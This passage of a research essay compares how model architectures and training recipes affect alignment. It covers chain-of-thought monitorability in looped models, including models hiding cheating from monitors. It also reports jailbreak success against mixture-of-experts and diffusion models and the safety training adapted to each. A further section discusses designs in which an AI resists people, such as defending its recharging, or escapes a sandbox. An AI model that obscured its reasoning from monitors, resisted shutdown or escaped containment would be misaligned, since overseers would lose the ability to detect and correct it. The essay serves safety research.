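Better evidence would require training new models. OpenAI could train three smaller networks with Astra's training recipe: one with loops, one without loops but with the same number of stored layers, and one with enough ordinary layers to match the looped network's depth. If the looped and deep networks were equally hard to monitor and the shallow one was easier, depth would be responsible, and the loops would matter only because they add depth. If all three were equally hard to monitor, the training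 recipe would probably be the cause.

The company should then measure each network before, during and after reinforcement learning. Korbak reported that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, so training seems to have contributed. But a looped network might respond more strongly to the same training, and only a comparison with an unlooped network would show that. Testing the hypothesis about pretraining text would require another copy, trained without the documents that describe chain-of-thought monitoring.

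### OpenAI's study of causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It uses two proxies for monitorability. One is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, which bears on whether it needs to write out its reasoning. The other is how well it can control its chain of thought, which bears on whether the text would stay informative if the model had a reason to change it.

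| Cause | Belongs to | What it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity of the base model | Both architecture and recipe | Reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some architectural changes | Architecture | Reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Recipe | Control over the chain of thought |
| Model-generated data | Recipe | Control over the chain of thought |

Architecture therefore does affect how readable a model's reasoning is, by changing how much the model needs to write down. This fits the mechanism that Korbak and colleagues described and gives the critics some support on the direction of the effect. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's position on Astra, because the company acknowledged that recurrent depth had some effect on monitorability and denied only that the effect was major. The dispute is still about the size of the effect in Astra.

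Perplexity is the average loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a different scale:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Reducing the loss to 1.9 lowers the perplexity to about 6.7.

A lower perplexity could plausibly improve silent reasoning because ordinary text often gives results without the working. To predict the last number in "37 × 24 = 888", a model has to do the multiplication within a single pass. Web pages contain many such cases, from the solution of a chess problem to the output of a program, and getting better at any of them lowers the loss a little. A model can do this without extra depth by making better use of its layers. So even if a model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, its capacity for silent reasoning could differ by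 more than that.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the relationship is strong and consistent across models, and adds that architectural changes such as loops can increase silent reasoning further. The post urges all the leading companies to publish how their base models' perplexities relate to what their finished models can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, though, so a correlation across models doesn't establish that perplexity itself is the cause. Comparisons between companies have a further problem, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model cuts it into tokens.

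Perplexity also depends on both architecture and training recipe. It falls with more training data or with an architecture that learns faster, as Olmo Hybrid did. If the relationship holds for hybrids, a hybrid should be somewhat better at reasoning silently than a transformer trained on the same number of tokens, even with the same number of layers and no loops. A company could therefore make its model somewhat harder to monitor by adopting an architecture that nobody had flagged as a risk to monitorability.

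OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, but acknowledges that its proxies are imperfect. A model that could do a calculation silently may still write it out, and one that can adjust its style on request may never hide anything. Unlike the recall of an actual monitor, the proxies measure what could go wrong rather than what currently does. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, the chain of thought doesn't have to fully explain how the model reached its answer, as long as an observer can tell from it whether, say, the model is about to cause harm.

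### Changing only the number of loops

The closest thing to an isolated test of loops comes from Thinking Machines, an American AI company. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) announces a looped mixture-of-experts model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The model uses 3.4 billion weights per token, or 5.4 billion counting repeats, so about one billion of those weights must be inside the loop. The company also released a research version with an adjustable number of loops, so anyone can change the depth without changing the weights.

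Without writing any reasoning, the research model could handle tasks that take a person about 16 seconds when it made one pass through the loop, and tasks that take 37 seconds when it made three. On a test of sequential reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had in training. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve with more passes, as we would expect if loops add steps but no room to store facts.

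As the number of loops increased, this model's chain of thought became shorter, giving a monitor less to read, but stayed legible. Its scores on sabotage tests also showed no upward trend.

The comparison holds data, objective and post-training fixed more strictly than any comparison of two separate models could. But the network was trained with a varying number of loops, so running it with a single pass may not be a fair baseline. A network trained from the start with a single pass might use that pass better, in which case the true effect of loops would be smaller than a factor of 2.3. The effect could also be larger, since a network trained from the start with three loops might use them better.

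If loops had the same proportional effect in Astra, they would account for only part of the unexplained 3.3- to 6-fold excess in silent reasoning. This estimate is rough because Astra is a far more capable model, AISI used a different test, and going from one pass to three may be a bigger relative change in depth than the one OpenAI made.

### Why reinforcement learning has had opposite effects

In March 2026, eight months before the November study, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reached a much more comforting conclusion about how well models can control their reasoning. It tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The models followed the instruction between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the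 time. They often kept failing to comply even after noting the failure in their reasoning.

The models were much better at following instructions about their final answers. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a companion post, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 61.9 percent of the time in its outputs and 2.7 percent of the time in its chain of thought. The low scores therefore aren't caused by a general inability to follow them.

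Larger models had somewhat more control, but the effect tapered off with size. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. In the version of Olmo 3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on mathematics, control fell by more than a factor of ten during that training. The architecture stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the training recipe affects control, at least in one small model.

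In Astra, the same kind of training coincided with an increase. Both findings can be true, because "reinforcement learning" covers very different methods. The Olmo model's training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and favored no particular style of reasoning, so the model could lose whatever ability it had to adjust its style. Astra's training was probably closer to what Pachocki described, with reasoning interspersed with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. A model that learns to follow instructions in those messages might also follow instructions in its reasoning.

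Model-generated data could work in a similar way. If a model learns from reasoning that earlier models wrote, it may learn to treat a chain of thought as something to compose, like any other text, and not only as a place to work things out. This mechanism is a guess, but a company could test it by training some copies of a model on human-written solutions and others on model-written solutions to the same problems, then measuring control in each copy.

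Scale could also reverse the effect of a given reward, since the model whose control fell has seven billion weights and Astra is surely much larger. The March finding was that control falls as reasoning gets longer, so comparing models at 750 to 1,250 tokens is fairer than pooling all their chains of thought. But Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol for the same problem, so its chains of that length probably come from harder problems than Sol's.

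Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative even when developers score only the model's outputs, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows.

### Training monitorability back in

If training can reduce monitorability, it may also be able to restore it. To do so, a developer needs a reward for informative reasoning that doesn't depend on any particular monitor, because a model might learn to satisfy the monitor without becoming more open. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, supply the underlying measure, the mutual information between the chain of thought $C$ and the output $Y$:

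$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Suppose a model cheats on half its coding tasks, and we only want to know whether it cheated. The initial uncertainty is one bit. If the model's reasoning always mentions the cheating, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If the reasoning looks the same either way, the mutual information is zero and a monitor reading it can do no better than a coin toss.

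In an intermediate case, suppose the model mentions its cheating 60 percent of the time and never claims to have cheated when it hasn't. If a monitor finds no mention of cheating, there is still a 29 percent chance that the model cheated. The mutual information is about 0.4 bits.

Anwar and colleagues show that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, because a model could reveal every instance of cheating in terms the monitor doesn't understand. They call the difference between what the text contains and what a monitor can extract from it the information gap.

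In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and two co-authors used the measure in a stage of post-training. Their method rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output, without using a monitor or labeled examples of misbehavior. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried, which had become less monitorable after earlier training that compressed their reasoning, trained them against a monitor or fine-tuned them on synthetic documents.

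It also helped models with undamaged reasoning. Monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer. Since the researchers changed the training of existing models without changing their architecture, these results show that a large part of monitorability depends on how a model is trained.

These results don't show that a training recipe can undo the effect of greater depth. The reward makes a model more likely to write informative reasoning, but a network deep enough to solve a problem in one pass still doesn't need to write anything. Its readability would then depend on a learned tendency, which later training could weaken without hurting performance. A shallower network would have to write out some of its reasoning to solve the same problem, whatever tendency it had learned.

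The variable-loop Inkling model would be well suited to measuring this difference. Researchers could give it Bakker and Anwar's training at one, three and ten passes, then continue with ordinary reinforcement learning and track how much misbehavior a monitor catches at each number of passes. If the benefit lasted equally long at all three, developers could largely make up for the extra passes through training. If it faded faster at ten, they would have to repeat the training or limit the number of passes.

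## When a new architecture needs a different safety recipe

Developers worked out most safety training on ordinary transformers, which use all their weights for every token and write from left to right. A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token, and a diffusion language model can write the end of an answer before the beginning. Researchers have found that ordinary refusal training can appear to work on both designs while leaving gaps, and they have proposed recipes suited to each. How much these gaps count against the architectures depends on how well the new recipes work and whether they would also have helped an ordinary transformer.

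### Refusal training in a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many, called experts. Its router turns a token's activations $x$ into a probability $p_e(x)$ for each expert $e$, and only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities contribute to the output:

$$y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e(x)\, f_e(x)$$

Here $f_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$. OLMoE, a small open model, has 64 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them per token.

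In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends it, so refusal examples that rarely reach an expert barely change it. Unlike in a network without a router, training can also lower the loss by changing the router so that harmful requests go to experts that already produce refusals. The other experts then stay unchanged, and a harmful request in unfamiliar wording may still reach them.

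In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortcut in OLMoE. After they fine-tuned all the model's weights to refuse three types of jailbreak, 99 to 100 percent of its responses were harmless. When they had the fine-tuned model process the same prompts with the original model's routing, the rate fell to between 54 and 61 percent. The original model's rate was between 10 and 47 percent, so only about a quarter to a half of the improvement remained.

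The fine-tuned experts had adapted to the new routing, so restoring the old routing may have caused some of that fall by disrupting the model in general. Measuring the model's ordinary abilities under the restored routing would help to settle this.

The alternative that Liang and colleagues propose, RASA, trains the experts and the router separately. It starts from pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one in plain wording that the model refuses and one in a jailbreak that succeeds. For each expert, it calculates

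$$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{plain request})$$

If the router selected an expert for 30 percent of the successful jailbreaks and 10 percent of the plain requests, $\Delta_e$ would be 0.2. RASA selects the 10 to 15 percent of experts with the highest $\Delta_e$, freezes the rest of the model, and trains those experts to refuse the jailbreaks. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to send jailbreaks along the same routes as plain requests. The two steps alternate for three rounds.

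| Model | Harmless responses to jailbreaks, before | After RASA | Harmless requests refused, before | After RASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10–47% | 98–100% | 17% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4–9% | 100% | 5% | 24% |

These results come from training on all three types of jailbreak at once. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen on a single type, only 0 to 50 percent of its responses to the other two were harmless, so the choice of data still mattered a lot. The harmless requests in the table come from XSTest and are designed to resemble harmful ones. RASA made both models refuse more of them, but fine-tuning all of Qwen's weights raised its refusals much further, to between 50 and 97 percent. A developer would normally mix helpful answers into safety training to prevent this, so a better version of the ordinary recipe might have come closer to RASA.

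The evidence that safety depends on particular experts is mixed. When Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts' original weights, harmless responses fell from 100 to 31 percent. Restoring randomly chosen experts lowered the rate only to 92 percent, but RASA had trained only the selected experts, so restoring most of the random ones changed little. In a more informative test, the team trained random experts instead. The models generally learned to refuse the targeted jailbreak about as well, but their refusals of harmless requests rose by 22 to 72 percentage points. Careful selection therefore seems to matter more for keeping the model useful than for making it refuse. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) also found that refusal was spread unevenly through three such models and that routing statistics were a poor guide to its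 location.

Routing can also change after safety training. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OLMoE to summarize conversations changed the routes that harmful requests took, especially in the upper layers. Its method, SafeMoE, keeps those routes close to the ones in the safety-trained model. SafeMoE did little against the jailbreaks in Liang and colleagues' tests.

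Another approach avoids the router by modifying shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. Many recent mixtures of experts have them, including Llama 4 and Qwen3.5. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trained small additions to the shared experts, equal to at most 0.25 percent of the model's weights, on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 61.3 to 8.5 percent in DeepSeekMoE-16B and from 20.7 to 2.4 percent in GLM-4.7-Flash, while average capability fell by less than one point. However, the paper compared these models with the developers' released versions, which had not been trained on the pairs, so training the whole model on them might have worked as well.

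None of these experiments includes an ordinary transformer with the same safety training, so they don't show that mixtures of experts are harder to align. Models with this design can still score well on safety, since the three safest in Li and colleagues' confounded ranking were all mixtures of experts.

### Why an opening refusal protects a diffusion model less

A left-to-right model can't revise its first words as it writes the rest of an answer. Once it has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", the most likely continuation is the rest of a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed on most tests by changing little beyond the opening. Such shallow training is a weakness even in left-to-right models, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) warns that these models can also turn harmful later in an answer.

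A masked diffusion model starts with an answer that is all blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, fills in some and leaves the others for later. It can write the middle of an answer while the opening is still blank, so training it to open with a refusal has less influence on the rest of the answer than it would in a model that writes from left to right.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, measured how far into generation safety training affected the predictions of LLaDA, an open diffusion model with eight billion weights. They took harmful answers to 150 prompts and compared the predictions of the safety-trained model and its base version as the blanks were filled in. The predictions differed strongly in the earliest steps, but the difference soon shrank, whether the blanks were filled from left to right, in random order or in order of the model's confidence.

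A2D responds by training the model to stop at any position. Ordinary diffusion training hides a random share $\lambda$ of an answer's tokens and teaches the model to restore them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{hidden}} \log q_\theta(y_i^{*} \mid \text{prompt, visible tokens})$$

The target $y_i^{*}$ is normally the original token, but when the answer is harmful, A2D changes every target to the end-of-text marker. If 40 of 100 tokens are hidden, the model learns to predict that marker in all 40 places. Because $\lambda$ varies evenly between almost zero and one, the model practices on answers ranging from nearly empty to nearly complete. Safe answers keep their original targets, so the model also learns when not to stop.

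Jeung and colleagues applied A2D to three diffusion models that already had some safety training, using a dataset of 30,000 examples. They compared it with ordinary refusal training and with preference training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over plain requests and four kinds of attack.

| Model | Before | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
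| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

The averages don't show that A2D's advantage over refusal training is much larger against attacks than on plain requests. On plain requests, refusal training lowered LLaDA's rate from 14.6 to 5.0 percent, and A2D lowered it to 2.1 percent. Against an attack designed for diffusion models, refusal training left the rate at 79.6 percent, while A2D lowered it to 1.3 percent. A company that tested only plain requests would therefore miss how vulnerable refusal training leaves the model to this attack.

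A2D did not make the models refuse any of the harmless requests in XSTest. On 70 longer prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, A2D lowered LLaDA's compliance from 55.7 to 47.1 percent, while ordinary refusal training lowered it to 25.7 percent. General knowledge and mathematics scores stayed within about two points of the originals.

We can't tell which part of A2D contributed most to its results. The refusal-trained models learned to write refusals and saw only the harmful part of the dataset, while the A2D models learned to stop and also saw safe answers. The comparison also didn't include a left-to-right model. Training such a model to stop partway through a harmful answer might help it too, because its refusals also tend to be shallow. In that case, part of A2D's benefit would not depend on the architecture.

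Safety depends on the order in which a model fills the blanks as well as on their position. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal words usually appeared among a diffusion model's top predictions within the first 8 percent of steps. Some sign of refusal appeared in 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model wrote the refusal words it had predicted at a rate of only 4.1 percent in those answers, compared with 98 percent in safe ones. A rule that writes a refusal word early if it persists in the model's predictions made the models safer without changing any weights, so deployment settings can be part of the remedy.

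### Are diffusion models safer or less safe?

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing in many small steps makes diffusion models safer, because later steps can pull an answer back toward refusal. One attack succeeded 16 percent of the time against LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50 percent against Llama-3-8B in earlier work. Several other attacks also did worse against diffusion models than against GPT-4o.

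But developers had given these models different safety training, and all the attacks were built for left-to-right models. An attack can fail because it is poorly suited to its target. The attack built for diffusion models succeeded more than 80 percent of the time before A2D. A fair comparison would require attackers to put the same effort into adapting to each architecture, just as a fair comparison of capability requires tuning each one equally.

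Diffusion models also differ from one another in safety. *DiffuGuard* (2025) found Dream the safest of the families it tested and suggests this is because Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model. LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch, was roughly as safe as current open left-to-right models. MMaDA did worst, perhaps because its developers had trained it heavily for reasoning without dedicated safety training. If these explanations are right, training history can matter more to safety than the choice between diffusion and left-to-right writing.

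Conversions like Dream's could allow a closer comparison. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes several methods for turning a left-to-right model into a diffusion model by further training. A team could convert one base model, give an unconverted copy the same amount of extra training, and then train both on the same refusal examples. It could train a second pair to stop at any point in a harmful answer. Comparing the two pairs would show whether A2D's advantage is larger for diffusion models, although both kinds of model would retain effects of left-to-right pretraining.

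Training both kinds of model from scratch avoids that problem, but the two may learn at different rates. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one of each on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for the same number of steps. The left-to-right model began to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000. A safety comparison at equal computation could therefore test the two models at different stages of learning.

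### An architecture altered for safety

A developer can change the architecture to make safety easier, instead of fitting the recipe to the architecture. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a new module halfway through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small transformer. The module reads the prompt and sets a safety bit to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The bit conditions the upper layers, and anyone with access to the model's internals can read it or set it by hand. Other bits in the module mainly affect the wording of an answer.

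The module first learned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe from 36,000 examples, half of each kind. The upper layers then learned from 9,000 ordinary prompts, each paired with both a helpful answer for when the bit was 1 and a refusal for when it was 0. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, the model had to rely on the bit to decide whether to help.

The comparison model was the same Llama without the module, fine-tuned on the 9,000 helpful answers.

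| Test | Original Llama | Fine-tuned baseline | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, attacks that succeeded, average | 27.3% | 10.05% | 6.4% |
| AdversarialQA, worst attack type for Safe Transformer | 29.6% | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| XSTest, harmful requests refused | 42.0% | 55.0% | 99.5% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 94.8% | 84.8% | 32.8% |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems solved | 36.1% | 33.6% | 24.0% |

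The Safe Transformer also brought attack success to almost zero on two other benchmarks, where the baseline averaged 14 and 25 percent. But the baseline was not trained on the 18,000 unsafe prompts or any refusals, so the two models differ in both architecture and safety data.

A further result suggests that most of the gain comes from the classifier, and so from the data that trained it. When Feng and colleagues fixed the bit at "safe", the model refused 39.0 percent of the harmful XSTest requests, slightly less than the original Llama, so the rest of the altered network had become no safer by itself. Feng and colleagues also attribute the weak result on one attack type partly to prompts unlike the classifier's training data.

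At the threshold used for the bit, much of the Safe Transformer's improvement on XSTest came from refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests not answered was 37 points for the original Llama, 40 for the baseline and 32 for the Safe Transformer. Its high refusal rate therefore doesn't mean it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. XSTest is deliberately hard, and a different threshold might give a better balance.

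Two more baselines would help show whether the extra safety comes from the new component or from the training data. One would fine-tune the unmodified Llama on the same safe and unsafe prompts, with refusals as the answers to the unsafe ones. The other would put a separate classifier, trained on the same 36,000 prompts, in front of the unmodified model and return a standard refusal whenever it flagged a request. If either baseline were as safe as the Safe Transformer while refusing harmless requests at the same rate, the new component would not be the reason for the extra safety. The component could still make the model easier to verify, since an engineer can see directly how the model classified a request.

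### Changing the cost or changing what is attainable

If a familiar recipe fails on a new architecture, the architecture may have made alignment more expensive or put the desired behavior out of reach. The difference is easiest to state with a target $b$ that includes refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and keeping a given level of capability. The cost of alignment for architecture $a$ is the effort that the cheapest successful recipe $r$ requires:

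$$C_a(b) = \min_r \{\, \text{effort}(r) : a \text{ trained with } r \text{ reaches } b \,\}$$

If an adapted recipe reaches the safety target, the architecture has changed, at most, how hard the target is to reach. If no recipe can reach it, the architecture has changed what is attainable.

Looped transformers can benefit from an adapted safety recipe. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model ran fewer loops, standard safety training made it refuse 86.5 percent of harmless requests, while training at randomly chosen depths helped it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

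RASA and A2D suggest that adapting safety training to a new architecture can take little extra computation. For OLMoE, finding the experts to train took about 20 minutes on one H100, and each round of training took about four minutes on four H100s. Discovering that the old recipe had failed probably takes more work, because both OLMoE and LLaDA looked adequately safe after ordinary training until researchers ran more demanding tests. Developers who adopt a new architecture therefore need new tests as well as new training.

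The extra work a new architecture requires also depends on how the old one responds to the new recipe. Suppose a standard recipe leaves a transformer fulfilling 5 percent of harmful requests and a diffusion model fulfilling 20 percent, and an adapted recipe brings the diffusion model down to 5 percent. That matches the transformer's original rate, but if the adapted recipe also brings the transformer down to 1 percent, the diffusion model is still behind, and the developer would need a better recipe to match the transformer's new rate.

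A single success proves that a safety target is attainable, but even many failures may only mean that nobody has tried the right recipe. For example, OLMoE trained with an extended version of RASA gave harmless responses only 45 to 55 percent of the time against an adaptive multi-turn attack. The same attack reportedly succeeded against GPT-4o 94.3 percent of the time, so its success against OLMoE gives little reason to blame the routing.

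To show that an architecture rules something out, you need an argument about its structure. For example, a recurrent model's state can lose an instruction, and training cannot teach the model to recover it. This limits the network but not necessarily the finished product, because a developer could add attention layers or have the surrounding program repeat the instruction.

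## Using the results to compare whole AI paradigms

Most of the comparisons so far involve networks that differ in one or two respects, but debates about the future of AI usually compare whole paradigms. For example, people often claim that language models are easier to align than reinforcement-learning agents. The same network can be either one, although the claim sounds like it is about two kinds of network.

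### One transformer in two paradigms

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a GPT-style transformer on recordings of Atari games. At each moment of a recorded game, the network received the state of the game and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards $r$ still to come:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

It then learned to predict the action that the recorded player took, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. To make the network play, a user asks for a score. If the user asks for 90 points and the network earns 10, the next request is for 80. The network therefore handles a reinforcement-learning problem without trying out actions during training. (The recordings themselves came from DQN, an agent that had learned by trial and error.)

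As a control, Chen and colleagues trained the same transformer with the same settings but without the return-to-go, so it could only imitate the recordings. On a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100, the control averaged 138.9 on Breakout and the Decision Transformer averaged 267.5. Both results varied widely over three seeds, and the control scored slightly higher on another game, Qbert. These scores measure capability, but they show that one extra input can turn an imitator into a model that pursues a target, with no change to the network's layers.

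Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, which can change whether the models are goal-directed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider a model trained only to predict human text not to be goal-directed. They say that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically gives it goals, but that even without this training, a surrounding program can make the model act on a goal written in its prompt.

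| System | Architecture | Objective | Data | Mode of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model | Usually a transformer | Predict the next token | Human text | Continues a text |
| Reasoning model working as an agent | Usually a transformer | Predict the next token, then earn rewards | Human text, then the model's own attempts | Takes actions with tools |
| Decision Transformer | Transformer | Predict the next action | Recorded games with scores | Plays for a requested score |
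| DQN | Convolutional network | Earn rewards | Its own play | Plays for a high score |

The base language model and DQN differ in every column, so a difference in alignability between them can't show which column is responsible.

### Breaking a paradigm into parts

A claim that one paradigm is safer than another becomes easier to check in five steps:

1. Break each paradigm into its architecture, objective, data and mode of use.
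2. State the safety advantage as something measurable, such as fewer attempts to cheat at equal skill.
3. Find the component that supposedly produces the advantage.
4. Ask whether a developer could move that component into the rival paradigm.
5. Look for a test that changes only that component, or design one.

People usually favor language models because these models learn human norms from text. This benefit comes from the training data and the objective of predicting it, and companies already bring both to reinforcement-learning agents by starting from a pretrained language model. The narrower question that remains is how much of the benefit lasts after the agent is trained on rewards.

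In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, chat scores mostly rose during reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model behave worse. The experiment is only a partial test, because the chat tests would not reliably expose a model that was hiding a long-term goal.

The same steps work for proposals that nobody has built at full scale. Two of the best known are by Turing Award winners, and a third is by a critic of both language models and their rivals. The three divide up as follows.

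| Proposal | Architecture | Objective | Data | Mode of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI | Separate modules for perception, prediction, cost and action | Predict the world and keep fixed costs low | Observations of the physical world | Searches for low-cost actions |
| Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI | Any suitable neural network | Estimate the probability that a statement is true | Text labeled as someone's claim, plus verified facts | Answers separate queries |
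| Steven Byrnes's brain-like AI | Not yet invented, but with a world model and a planner | Maximize reward | The system's own experience | Plans, acts and keeps learning |

### LeCun's built-in costs

LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, wants AI to choose actions by predicting their consequences. In a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2023) describes a world model that predicts the state resulting from an imagined series of actions. A task objective measures how far that state is from the goal, and a guardrail objective adds fixed terms meant to ensure safety. If we simply add the two costs, the system looks for

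$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \big[\, C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}(a)) + C_{\text{guard}}(\hat{s}(a)) \,\big]$$

where $a$ is a series of actions and $\hat{s}(a)$ is the predicted result.

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room where a child is playing. The direct route has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 10, because the robot would hit the child. A detour has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost. The robot takes the detour because its total cost is 3, compared with 11 for the direct route. If the child is under a blanket and the guardrail fails to detect the danger, the direct route has a total cost of only 1, so the robot takes it.

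*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) presents such systems as steerable and safe. LeCun calls this design an architecture, which it is in an everyday sense, but the safety has to come from the cost functions and from the rule that every action must pass through the search. A developer could keep every module and still write dangerous cost functions. Part of this would transfer to a language-model agent. The surrounding program could use the model to generate several plans, predict their results and discard any with a high guardrail cost, but the model's training would still determine which plans it generated.

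LeCun's 2022 paper proposed an AI whose most basic costs, such as pain, hunger and curiosity, are hard-wired and untrainable to prevent a drift toward bad behavior. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that these drives give an AI reasons to resist people. For instance, an AI that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging.

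LeCun also suggested cost functions that would make an AI enjoy human company, praise and joy. Byrnes imagines training a model on human ratings to recognize these things, then freezing it inside the cost module. An AI could score very well by keeping people on a permanent heroin drip while they thanked it. A powerful planner would also search through far more situations than the raters had seen and would tend to pick those where the score was wrong, and because the model was frozen, the errors would remain.

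Byrnes had to guess at the details, and the guess differs from LeCun's text only in that Byrnes's model rates video frames, while LeCun's cost module receives a representation of the world's state from the perception module or world model. LeCun's design might prevent some crude tricks with images, but the module would still have to evaluate states unlike any its designers had considered.

A researcher could test the dispute by keeping the world model and planner fixed and varying how many plans the planner considers. If Byrnes is right, as the planner considers more plans, the penalty the guardrail assigns should eventually fall while the harm, as people judge it, rises. Running the same test on a language-model agent with the same guardrail would show whether LeCun's design offers anything beyond the guardrail.

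LeCun's recent statements put more weight on engineering than on motivation. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. In Seoul on October 12, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (金融界, 2026). But a sandbox is part of how a system is used. If leaks explain the incidents, an objective-driven agent in the same sandbox could escape too, provided its cost function gave it a reason to. LeCun's case against language models is also largely about capability. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end, but they could still be easier to align even if he is right.

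### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. In their proposed Scientist AI, they keep the intelligence, restrict the ability to act, and try to eliminate the goals. The system consists of a world model that proposes explanations for the data and a neural network that uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Its training objective doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers, so training doesn't reward it for favoring one outcome over another.

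The training data also change. An ordinary language model trained on a web page that claims the Earth is flat learns to produce such sentences. Scientist AI would learn that somebody made the claim, then estimate separately whether it is true. Possible explanations for the sentence would include that the Earth is flat and that a group of people mistakenly believes it is.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the safety bet behind Scientist AI as architectural, but Bengio said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the method "doesn't care about what is the architecture" and changes only the training objective and the processing of the data. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI does set one structural condition, that nothing may persist from one query to the next. It explicitly allows a recurrent network that resets its state each time, so a state-space model that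 does this would also qualify.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the argument into a mathematical bound:

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If networks with random weights are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous network would be at most one in a billion.

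Architecture still affects $R_{\text{shell}}$, because it helps determine which functions random weights produce. $R_{\text{shell}}$ plays the same role here as $P(f)$ in the earlier argument about inductive bias. So the training method may work with any architecture, but the strength of the guarantee could still differ between architectures.

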